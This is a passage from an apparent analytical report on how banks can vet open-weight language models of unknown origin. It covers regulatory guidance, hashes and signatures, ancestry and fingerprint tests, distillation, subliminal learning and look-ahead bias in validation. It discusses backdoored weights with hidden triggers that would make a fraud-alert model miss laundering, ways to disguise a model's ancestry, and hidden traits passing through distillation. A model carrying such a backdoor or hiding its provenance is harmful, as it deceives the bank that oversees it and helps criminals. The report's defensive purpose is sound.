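For a free download the shorter text is in some ways a better fit, because a bank wouldn't have to explain why it has no certificate of insurance from an uploader known only by a username. But the proposal also changes how a bank decides which relationships need close attention. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank should apply more rigour where a third party supports a critical activity, which can include an activity where the third party's failure would expose the bank to significant risk. Under the proposal, as Morrison Foerster describe it, a relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or, with a material likelihood, serious financial harm. Disruption is the wrong test for the alert model, because the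 uploader can no longer interrupt it, and if it has a backdoor, it will keep running while the bank fails to report suspicious payments. A bank could read "disrupted" widely enough to include this, and the agencies could easily make that reading explicit in the final version.

### What SR 26-2 asks about vendor models

The other relevant American text is the last section of SR 26-2, on vendor and other third-party products. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies include "parameter values" among these products, and downloaded weights are literally parameter values. The guidance excludes generative AI, so the section probably applies only to the classifier version of the alert model, which returns a score.

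Under the section, a bank should understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The bank can measure performance itself. It can read parts of the design, such as the number of layers, from the configuration file, but not the reasons for them. It has no information about the development data. The bank should also document, justify and evaluate any adjustments it makes to suit its own business, and it can do all of this because it did the fine-tuning itself. The validation file for the alert model could therefore cover the last few weeks of the model's history thoroughly but contain almost nothing about what came before.

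The agencies acknowledge that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, because components may be proprietary. This explanation applies only if somebody has the records and is withholding them. After several rounds of anonymous modification, it is quite possible that nobody has a complete set.

### When a company stands in between

Many banks will get an open-weight model through a company they have a contract with, and the duties then depend on what that company does.

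If a cloud host only rents out computing power, the bank chooses and loads the model file itself. The host then owes the bank security and availability, but no vendor is responsible to the bank for the model, just as if the bank had used its own servers. If the host offers the model as a ready-made service, it also chooses the file and the software that runs it, and may change either. The bank should then try to get a contract that names the exact version and requires notice before any change. The 2023 guidance calls for the bank to review how the host selects and oversees its subcontractors. It uses "subcontractor" for any supplier whose help a third party enlists, which is broad enough to include the model's developer. But a host that downloaded the weights from a public page has no more influence over the developer than the bank would have had.

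A software firm that builds the model into a fraud-screening product can owe much more. Because it sells a result, the bank can ask for performance levels, an indemnity, the name of the base model and a warning before the firm replaces it. Banks don't always get what they ask for. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' finding that core providers, the companies that run banks' central account systems, sometimes offer little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. If the firm started from an anonymous derivative, it couldn't tell the bank who trained the model, though its indemnity might cover some of the damage.

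The guidance names independent consultants as third parties. A consultant who fine-tunes the alert model is responsible for protecting the bank's customer data and for giving the bank a full record of the work: the examples, the settings, and the model file before and after. The background checks that the guidance advises matter more than usual here, because someone who controls the fine-tuning examples is well placed to plant a backdoor. The consultant wouldn't normally be responsible for the base model unless the bank had also asked for advice on which one to use.

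In none of these arrangements does the legal duty to report suspicious activity move away from the bank.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, sets compulsory terms for contracts with suppliers of ICT (information and communication technology) services. It defines these services as digital and data services that someone provides through ICT systems "on an ongoing basis". A file that a bank downloads once and runs on its own servers doesn't fit this definition well, since nobody provides anything after the download. However, the register of suppliers that firms must keep has a category for software licences, which is an argument for counting such a file as an ICT service. A paid licence with updates and support probably counts, while a free download without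 them probably doesn't.

DORA still applies to the bank when there is no vendor. The model is a software asset on the bank's systems, which the bank has to record, protect and test, and DORA's list of suitable tests includes analyses of open-source software. But the bank has no supplier on which to impose requirements by contract.

DORA also lets European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they published their first list of 19 critical providers, mostly cloud, telecoms, data and IT services companies. The authorities can inspect these companies, make recommendations and fine them up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day they fail to cooperate. But the authorities choose providers by the services that financial firms buy from them, so a developer that only gives weights away would be hard to designate. Google and Microsoft, which are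 on the list for their cloud businesses, also publish open-weight models, so the authorities would at least have an existing contact at those two developers.

The EU's AI Act regulates model developers directly, requiring those who offer general-purpose models in the EU to give technical documentation to firms that build on them. But it exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk, so a bank using an exempt model is not guaranteed the documentation and has no contract under which to demand it.

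Britain's regime for critical third parties works similarly. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and the regulators can then set resilience standards and require incident reports. The supplier can be abroad, but it must provide services to financial firms. A hidden flaw in a model file that British banks already hold isn't obviously a failure in anyone's service.

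The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement on outsourcing, SS2/21, gives off-the-shelf machine-learning models and open-source software as examples of third-party arrangements that may not be outsourcing. The regulator still expects banks to assess the risks of these arrangements and apply suitable controls. This answers the question that the American guidance leaves open, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

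### Hosting the model in-house

Self-hosting removes several of the risks that third-party guidance was written to control. The bank has a fixed version of the model that its staff can inspect, and customer data stays inside the bank as long as it also blocks the server's outgoing connections. No provider can retire the model, raise its price or cut off access by going bankrupt.

In exchange, the bank has to patch the software that runs the model, notice misuse, and hire people who can diagnose faults, all of which a provider would otherwise do. It also loses a provider it could hold responsible. It is less clear how much knowledge the bank gives up, since developers of closed models rarely disclose their training data either. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) concedes that banks may be unable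 to get development information or test results from large vendors, and that even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply what the guidance contemplates. But such a vendor knows who trained its model, keeps records that a court could demand, and would lose customers if someone found a backdoor. A bank mainly worried about leaks and outages has good reason to host its own model, but a bank mainly worried about sabotage should care much more about who made the model than about where it runs.

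Licences restore a little of the bank's dependence on the developer. A developer can release its next version under stricter terms. This normally doesn't affect existing copies under a permissive licence (Apache 2.0 describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable), but the fix for a serious fault might come only in the new version. Other licences are more restrictive. Meta can terminate its Llama licences if a user breaches them, and the user must then delete the model. Its Llama 4 terms also withhold the licence from companies based in the EU. An uploader can't grant rights they never had, so if the alert model is derived from Llama but its page carries an MIT label, the bank may be breaching Meta's terms without having seen them.

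### Many banks on one base model

Under SR 26-2, banks should look at risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because shared data or methods can make several models fail together. Models at different banks can fail together for the same reason. Suppose 20 banks each run a model with a 5% chance of containing some serious hidden fault. If the faults are independent, one bank is affected on average, and the chance that ten or more are affected is about one in 90 million. If all 20 models derive from one base model and the fault comes from there, the average is still one, but there is a 5% chance that all 20 have it. The real risk would be somewhere between the two, because fine-tuning might remove the fault from some of the derivatives. Money launderers commonly spread payments over several banks, so they would gain far more from a trigger that works at all of them than from one that works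 at a single bank.

This differs from the concentration that supervisors usually worry about. The Consumer Bankers Association describes banks as depending on a handful of cloud companies and AI developers, where the fear is largely of an outage or a supplier too powerful to argue with. Open weights help with both, since every copy keeps running if the developer disappears. But they don't reduce the risk of a shared defect, and they make one harder to detect. DORA's registers allow authorities to count how many firms use the same cloud company, but if 20 banks used 20 differently named derivatives of one base model, the registers would show no common supplier, and free downloads might not be entered at all. Supervisors could easily ask for the base model in the same returns, though only some banks would know the answer.

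### The trade associations and responsibility

The Consumer Bankers Association wrote its May 2026 paper with the Independent Community Bankers of America and two financial technology industry groups, the American Fintech Council and the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards. Before writing it, the four groups held a roundtable that included JPMorgan Chase, Capital One, Anthropic, and current and former officials of the banking agencies. The discussion was off the record, so readers can't tell who held which view. The four groups also represent firms that would benefit from narrower duties.

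The associations' main complaint is that banks lack bargaining power. Large suppliers can refuse to provide information or accept audits, and banks often have no alternative, so the associations ask examiners not to criticise a bank for failing to get what "is not commercially obtainable". They also want the agencies to confirm that a bank's duties stop at the companies it has a contract with. A bank would check how its supplier manages subcontractors, but it wouldn't itself vet subcontractors at any level. Some participants thought DORA too prescriptive on this point. The problem is worst for small banks, and Ni (2026), in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*, reports that community bank executives want regulatory standards to account for the added risk.

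Banks told the associations that they cite specific passages of the guidance when a supplier resists, and some feared losing that leverage if the agencies made the text more general. One participant cited the exclusion of generative AI from SR 26-2 as the kind of change that could do damage. Four months later the agencies proposed to drop many of the passages banks rely on, although the associations had not asked for less detailed guidance.

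These arguments are reasonable for a cloud company that won't answer a questionnaire, but they apply poorly to free downloads. No dominant supplier forced the anonymous model on the bank, which could have chosen one with a known developer. And if third-party duties extended only as far as the contract, a model with no contract would involve none, so a bank could reduce its obligations by picking a supplier it knew less about. The associations were surely not thinking of this case, but the agencies would need to exclude this case if they adopted the rule.

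The paper's proposal for "circuit breakers" is more useful. The associations want examiners to give more weight to whether a bank can detect a failing system, isolate it and switch to a backup, and less to exhaustive paperwork before launch. A self-hosting bank can switch off its model without asking anyone, but it must first notice the failure, and it may see no sign of one when the model wrongly closes alerts.

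Supervisors haven't changed their position on responsibility. Under the 2023 guidance, using third parties "does not diminish" a bank's duty to operate safely and lawfully, and Morrison Foerster expect banks to remain liable under the proposal too. McKenzie (2026) argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems they didn't design and can't see into. Holding the bank responsible is easier to defend for a free download, because the bank is the only party that chose the model, can test it and can turn it off. It may seem harsh where a supplier holds all the information.

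Supervisors also have few alternatives. Under the Bank Service Company Act, the American agencies can examine companies that perform services for banks, and the associations suggest using this power, or the prospect of it, against uncooperative suppliers. But someone who uploads a file to a public page performs no service for any particular bank. The FDIC is working with trade groups on an independent body to help certify bank vendors, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026), but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to seek certification.

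Such a body might do more good by examining models. The 2023 guidance already allows banks to pool their due diligence, within antitrust law, as long as each considers what the results mean for its own use. Pooling suits open weights unusually well because every bank that downloads a given release gets the same file. Ten banks could jointly pay for one deep examination of a popular base model instead of ten shallow ones, and each would then need to test only what its own fine-tuning had changed.

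## Checking a model's files and tracing its ancestry

A validator who can't question a model's maker can still examine the files the bank downloaded. Checking them takes little work and gives mostly conclusive results, but it reveals little about how the model behaves. Ancestry tests, which show whether the model descends from a particular base model, take more work and are most useful when the model's stated origin may be false.

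### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual method, the code has 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to create a different file with the same code. So if the validator records the hashes before testing, and they match the hashes of the files on the production server, the bank is running the model it tested. The record should cover the tokenizer, the configuration and any adapter as well as the weights, because someone could change the model's answers without changing the weights, for example by adding an instruction to the conversation template in the configuration.

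A hash is less useful for showing that the original download was the correct file. If the uploader posts the hash on the same page as the file, an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer signs the hashes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that key and that the files haven't changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. It signs a list of the hashes of every file in the model's folder, so replacing either the weights or the tokenizer invalidates the signature. Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that ties the signature to an online account and records it in a public log.

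A valid signature shows who released a file, or at least who controlled the key or account. It doesn't show that the model's behaviour is sound, because a developer who had planted a backdoor could still sign the file. For the alert model, a signature might only confirm that the files came from the username on the page. Verma and Patel, writing for Trend Micro, which sells security products, report in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that developers rarely sign models and that some signatures don't cover the weights. A missing signature is therefore not suspicious by itself, but one that fails verification is.

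### Code in the files

Loading a model can be dangerous even if the bank never prompts it. Older model files often use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include running a program. Verma and Patel give the example of a file that opens a connection to the attacker as soon as someone loads it. A safer format is safetensors, which contains only a short header and the model's weights. It has no place for instructions, so a correctly written loader won't run any. A bank that has only a pickle file can convert it to safetensors on an isolated machine. Conversion removes the code but copies the weights exactly, including any behaviour trained into them.

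If a model needs its own code to load, an engineer has to read or rewrite that code. Scanners can help by searching for actions that a model doesn't need, such as opening a network connection. Verma and Patel cite a study in which the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. That rate is at most about one in 2,500, though it excludes any malicious code JFrog missed. A clean scan is decent evidence against ordinary malware but no evidence against a backdoor, which is a pattern in the weights and needs no code.

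### AI bills of materials

The House committees recommended AI bills of materials. SPDX 3.0, an existing standard format for them, has fields for a model's name, version, authors, datasets and software dependencies. Verma and Patel propose adding hashes of the weights, a history of fine-tuning and the results of tests for triggers. With such a list for every product, a bank could quickly find each system that contains a faulty model.

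But whoever fills in the list can lie. An uploader can falsely enter "Llama 3.1" as the base model and still sign the list and have every hash match. The bank has to examine the weights to check the claim.

### Testing whether two models are related

The tokenizer and the shape of the network usually narrow the search to a few possible base models. The validator can then use the test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) to check whether two models began from separate random starts. Developers who train a model from scratch first fill the network with random numbers, so two models trained separately start with different weights. A fine-tuned model starts with the weights of an existing model and usually ends up close to them.

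It is hard to know how close two models must be to raise suspicion. Zhu and colleagues set a baseline using the thousands of hidden units in each layer, whose order is arbitrary. Reordering the units along with their connections doesn't change the network's outputs. If two models had separate random starts, unit 17 in one has no reason to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so related models should match much better in their original order than after a shuffle.

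The test has three steps:

1. Compute a similarity statistic, s, for the two models. One option is the distance between their weights with a minus sign in front, so that closer models score higher.
2. Randomly reorder the hidden units of one model, moving their connections with them, and compute the statistic again. Do this T times.
3. Count how many of the shuffled copies have a statistic at least as large as s, and calculate

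p = (1 + number at least as large) / (T + 1)

If the models are unrelated, the original order is just one more random order, so s is equally likely to have any rank among the T + 1 values, and a very small p is unlikely. With T = 99, if none of the shuffled copies is as similar as the original, p = (1 + 0) / 100 = 0.01, and the models are probably related. If 74 of them are at least as similar, p = 75 / 100 = 0.75, which is the value Zhu and colleagues report for Llama 2 and Amber, a separately trained model.

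With 99 copies, p can't fall below 0.01 however close the relationship is. If the validator compared the alert model with 200 unrelated models, about two would match at that level by chance. Using more copies lowers the minimum but takes more computing. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster statistic. They pair up the units of the two models by similarity, measure how well the pairing follows the original order, and combine the results across layers. For related models, this gave p-values too small for the computer to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷.

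The researchers tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), or 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. A bank fine-tuning a model on a few years of alerts would use far less text. Among larger models, the researchers confirmed that a leaked model from the French developer Mistral is related to Llama 2, and found no sign that Palmyra-Fin, a finance model of the same size, is related to it.

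To check for false alarms, they trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them using four tests at each of four stages. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many comparisons.

An uploader can easily defeat the basic tests by fine-tuning a model and then shuffling its hidden units. Shuffling leaves every answer unchanged but makes the model look unrelated to its base. Zhu and colleagues developed a more robust version. In most current language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who shuffles the units has to move both sets together or the outputs will change. The test matches the two models' units once by each set and checks whether the two matchings agree, so shuffling doesn't help the uploader. It still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained individual layers from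 scratch. It also works on models of different shapes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had cut down to make Llama 3.2-3B. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, although on 141 unrelated pairs they were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be.

If the alert model matched a known base model, the bank would have a licence to read, a developer to contact and a clean file for comparison, but it still wouldn't know what the anonymous uploader had done to the model afterwards. A failure to match is weaker evidence, since the true base model may not be among the candidates or may never have been public.

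### Fingerprints, and models behind an interface

A fingerprint is a compact summary of a model that lets someone compare it with others without going through all their weights each time. Some fingerprints survive later changes to a model better than others. The one described in *SELF* (2025), built from mathematical properties of the weight matrices, still linked a copy of Llama 2 to the original after fine-tuning heavy enough to ruin the copy's performance. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two other weight-based fingerprints, PCS and ICS, became clearly less reliable on some extensively fine-tuned models. Two further methods held up fairly well under quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely.

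None of this works if the model is inside a vendor's fraud-screening product and the bank sees only its answers. For these cases, *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) presents a method called LLMPrint. The researchers search for a prompt that makes the base model much more likely to output certain words than others, then check whether the suspect model shows the same pattern. Using only the models' outputs, they recognised 94% of the further-trained derivatives of a Llama model and 88% of its quantized versions. For a Mistral model, the figures were 88% and 97%. They wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of unrelated models. The method also worked in a test on 70 public merges of the Llama model, which combine the weights of several parent models. A real product may be harder to test, because the vendor can add its own instructions to every prompt or return only a score.

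Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), such fingerprints survived quantization, and most survived further fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. A fingerprint of this kind is technically a harmless backdoor, so its persistence suggests that harmful backdoors could survive the same changes. The fingerprint is of little use to a bank unless the developer reveals the prompt or runs the test for it.

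The method with the most rigorous statistics has a similar limitation. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) give exact p-values from a suspect model's outputs, but running them requires the original training data and the order in which the developer used it. Developers rarely release either. The paper proposes that developers disclose only part of this information, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could run the tests. Even then, the tester needs a lot of text from the suspect model or has to retrain several models for comparison.

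### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Distillation is a form of ancestry that leaves no record in the weights. The student model is trained on text generated by the teacher model, so the two can have different random initial weights and even different architectures. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent by definition, and a bank that ran their test on a student and its teacher should expect to find no relationship.

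This became a political issue in September 2026 with the US advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly used middlemen to get around regional restrictions, and cut their costs by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The agencies allege, for instance, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They also say that Z.ai, whose GLM 5.2 Hugging Face used after its break-in, had distilled billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026.

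Some of the details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later DeepSeek versions, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after mid-2025. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that when American officials made the claim about Kimi K3 in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence of distillation.

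The six companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. DeepSeek had said earlier that it trained V3 on material from the web and had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, as Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* notes. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry calling the accusations groundless, describing distillation as common practice and saying that some American companies have distilled Chinese models. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as is known, any of the companies has answered the specific claims.

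A bank can't settle this dispute by testing, but one of the agencies' recommendations could affect the models it downloads. The agencies advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect a customer is distilling, to make the data less valuable. If a developer does this and the distiller doesn't notice, the distiller will train its own model on the altered responses. A bank that later downloads that model could inherit faults that the American developer introduced deliberately, even though neither developer targeted the bank.

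### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that don't appear in the teacher's text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest, so a person reading the training data would see only numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite unusually often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the experiment.

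Cloud and colleagues found that this happens when teacher and student share a base model, and they gave a mathematical reason. If both start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any subject, also moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction. This does not hold for models that start from different weights.

Later work suggests that the teacher and student may not strictly need to share a base model, though sharing one makes the effect much larger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models for three animals. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), which used small models and many more runs, did find transfer between different models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of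 students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and among those the median rise was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, the share was 14% and the median rise was 2.5 points.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues raised a Qwen student's preference for wolves from 9% to 50% by training an adapter of the right size, but the preference reached only 13% when they left out the standard opening instruction used in training. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, although Tang and colleagues did find it in a small model trained that way. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that more data makes the trait stronger and more specific. In one experiment, students learned from a teacher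 that had been told to be evil. AI judges rated 11% of the answers unsafe after 10,000 training examples and 34% after 40,000, against 2% for a control. A bank that tested a small pilot version could therefore miss a problem that appears at full scale.

Most of this research concerns visible traits like favourite animals, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors too. Claude and Kimi presumably don't share a base model, so any subliminal transfer between them is likely to be weak. A bank would face a greater risk if it distrusted the alert model and replaced it by training a clean copy of the same base model on the alert model's recommendations. Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, so reading the recommendations for anything suspicious wouldn't be enough. Starting from an unrelated base model would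 be safer, and the bank can check that it is unrelated with an independence test. The bank would still have to deal with ordinary errors in the recommendations, which any student model would learn.

### Country of origin as a screening rule

Since so much about a model's history is hard to establish, some banks and governments screen by the developer's country. The security case for this is reasonable. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and a developer acting on state orders could put a backdoor in its official release. The hashes would match, the signature would be valid and the ancestry would be as described, so the developer's country might be a bank's only warning. The rule is also easy to apply to a model whose maker is known. Goldman Sachs's preference for American open models is probably the most cautious position that still allows open weights.

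However, part of the official case for screening doesn't apply to downloaded weights. According to Dawn, many governments that ban their officials from using DeepSeek cite data privacy. That is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but a bank that runs the weights on isolated servers sends DeepSeek no data. The rule also raises costs, since Chinese open-weight models have undercut American ones on price for two years, as The Next Web notes.

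The main objection is that the rule misses tampered files, which can come from any country. If the bank looked only at the base model, an anonymous derivative of an American one would pass. The country label may also be false, in which case the rule mostly excludes developers who are honest about where they are. Even with an accurate label, a model can be hard to classify. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a Chinese base model, and if the September advisory is right, Kimi K3 is a Chinese model trained partly on the output of an American one. Casper and colleagues warn that complicated supply chains like these also make it harder to decide who is accountable for any harm.

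A bank could reasonably use country of origin to decide how closely to examine a model from a known developer, especially for systems that a foreign government might want to disrupt. It should not treat country of origin as a substitute for knowing who made the file. Money launderers have the clearest motive to plant a trigger in the alert model, and they could start from any popular base model and upload the result under a new name. A bank that rejected signed releases from Chinese developers, whom it can identify, could still accept the launderers' file without knowing who made it.

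## Validating a model without records of its training data

An ancestry test may show the bank which base model the alert model comes from, but it won't show what text the model was trained on. Validators of ordinary models rely heavily on records of training data. In SR 26-2, for example, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies mention "out-of-sample and out-of-time testing", which uses cases that the developer held back or that came later than the training data. Without such records, a validator has to find other methods, and some are much better than others.

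### What development data is for

With a credit model, the validator checks whether the past borrowers in the training data resemble the people the bank lends to now, and whether the data contain errors or gaps. The validator also looks for patterns such as loan officers rejecting good applicants from one neighbourhood, because a model may learn to do the same. The bank's lawyers want to know whether the developer had the right to use the data, especially personal data. Records of the training data also show which loans the developer used, so that the validator can test on different ones.

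The bank can check whether the alert model suits its own customers without training records, by testing the model on a random sample of recent alerts. Poor training data will also show up as mistakes in that test, at least for the kinds of alert in the sample. Tests of the model's answers can reveal some kinds of bias. No test can establish whether the developer used the training data legally, because the weights don't show whether it had permission to copy a book, so the bank depends on what the developer discloses. Records showing that the test data was kept out of training are the hardest to replace, because if the two overlap, the validator's other test results may be wrong as well.

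### Look-ahead bias

Suppose a bank back-tests a language model's ability to spot companies heading for default by giving it company accounts from 2019 and comparing its answers with what happened next. If the developer trained the model in 2025, the training text probably included news of the bankruptcies, so the model may recall the outcomes instead of predicting them. This is called look-ahead bias, and it makes the model perform better in the back-test than it will on future cases.

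*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) suggests asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. That knowledge wouldn't change an amount copied from an invoice, but it could change a judgement of risk. The alert model makes such judgements, so in principle it could rely on its memory of later events. Most alerts concern private customers whom no public text mentions, so the model has nothing to recall. The exceptions are companies that prosecutors later charged or regulators later fined. Validators like to include these cases because nobody disputes the right answer, but they are also the cases the model is most likely to have read about.

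Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. It was right for 40% of quarters after its actual training cut-off in October 2023. Fewer than ten such quarters had passed when they finished the paper, so the 40% figure is very imprecise, but no forecaster comes close to 98%.

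Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, tested the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it a company's name and a date, but no news, and asked it to say whether the share price went up or down that day, or that it didn't know. They added up the probabilities it gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Across headlines from 2012 to 2023, the total for "up" and "down" was at least 0.95 in roughly 23% of cases. Across 7,806 queries about 2024, after the model's cut-off, the total never reached 0.0001.

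To check whether this recall affected forecasts, the researchers then asked the model to rate each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price. On average, next-day returns were 0.21 percentage points higher for each one-step improvement in the rating. Where recall was one standard deviation stronger, this difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. If the model had only been reasoning from the headline, its recall of the day shouldn't have mattered. However, heavily reported events may also be ones where headlines move prices more, which could explain part of the result. When the task was to predict companies' investment from earnings calls, the same increase in recall strengthened the link between prediction and outcome by only about 12%.

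### How large the effect is

Other estimates of look-ahead bias vary widely. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text available at each date, to keep out later information. A trading strategy using one of these models had about the same risk-adjusted return as one using a state-of-the-art model, so He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that task. By contrast, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a study, *Profit Mirage*, in which AI trading agents' Sharpe ratios (return relative to risk) fell by 51 to 62% after the training cut-off.

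Look-ahead bias doesn't explain all of a fall like that, because a model legitimately knows more about the period just before its cut-off than about later periods. Someone who stopped reading the news in June would likewise forecast July better than December. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cut-off. None of the models could have memorised an answer, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A validator who only compared scores before and after a date would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't separate memory from legitimate knowledge, however many questions the validator asks.

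They also show why a vague memory can do a lot of damage. In their model, recall pulls the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w is the strength of the recall, from 0 to 1, and the squared error shrinks to (1 − w)² times its size without recall. If a model without recall gives a company a 20% chance of default and the company defaults, the squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. With w = 0.5, the forecast becomes 60% and the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.16. Vague recall seems to be common. *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 recalled past inflation and unemployment closely but was much worse on GDP growth, where its answers blended first estimates with later revisions.

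### Remedies

The simplest remedy, telling the model to ignore later information, doesn't work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models economic statistics for a past date, told them to use no other knowledge from after an earlier cut-off, and asked for a forecast. They then repeated the request with the same statistics but a date far in the future. A model that followed the instruction would give the same range of forecasts both times, and none of the models tested did. Filtering document searches by date doesn't reliably prevent leakage either. In *TEMPO* (2026), news about later events got through the filter, and for some tasks the search made leakage worse.

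Masking names and dates works better for obscure companies than for famous ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year. It recognised every masked call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Masking can also remove information the task requires, so a lower score on masked cases doesn't prove the model was relying on memory.

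A bank with open weights can also adjust the model's probabilities as it runs. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, look for a prompt that brings out what a model remembers, then use it to reduce the influence of those memories on the answer. Across 11 models, this raised the correlation between rankings before and after the cut-off from 0.779 to 0.846, which is a useful gain, although the rankings already largely agreed without the adjustment.

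Models trained only on text up to a given date avoid the problem. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced one whose data stops in 1999, which leaves more than two decades of events to test it on. The largest model in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and comes close to Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size, on language comprehension and common-sense reasoning. These models are still much weaker than the best open-weight ones, and testing them doesn't validate the alert model, so they are more useful as a comparison.

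The most reliable way to avoid testing a model on its own training data is to use events that happened after training. Developers' stated cut-offs are often vague, so Eliseev and Seleznev prefer to count from the release date. If a bank recorded the file's hash when it downloaded the model, the download date is even safer, because the file can't contain anything that happened later, whoever made it. The bank then only has to keep the test cases out of its own fine-tuning data. This method is slow because the bank has to wait for new alerts and for investigators to settle them, so it may need to run the model alongside its existing process for some months before relying on it.

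### A hypothetical example

Suppose the bank downloaded the alert model in January 2026. The validator tests it on 1,000 company alerts from 2024 and 1,000 from after the download. Investigators have settled all 2,000 alerts, and none is in the bank's fine-tuning data. As a control, the validator also tests a model from a known developer whose training data stops in 2023. The bank has fine-tuned both models in the same way. All the figures are invented.

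| | 2024 alerts | Alerts after download | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert model | 92% correct | 81% correct | 11 points |
| Control model | 84% correct | 80% correct | 4 points |

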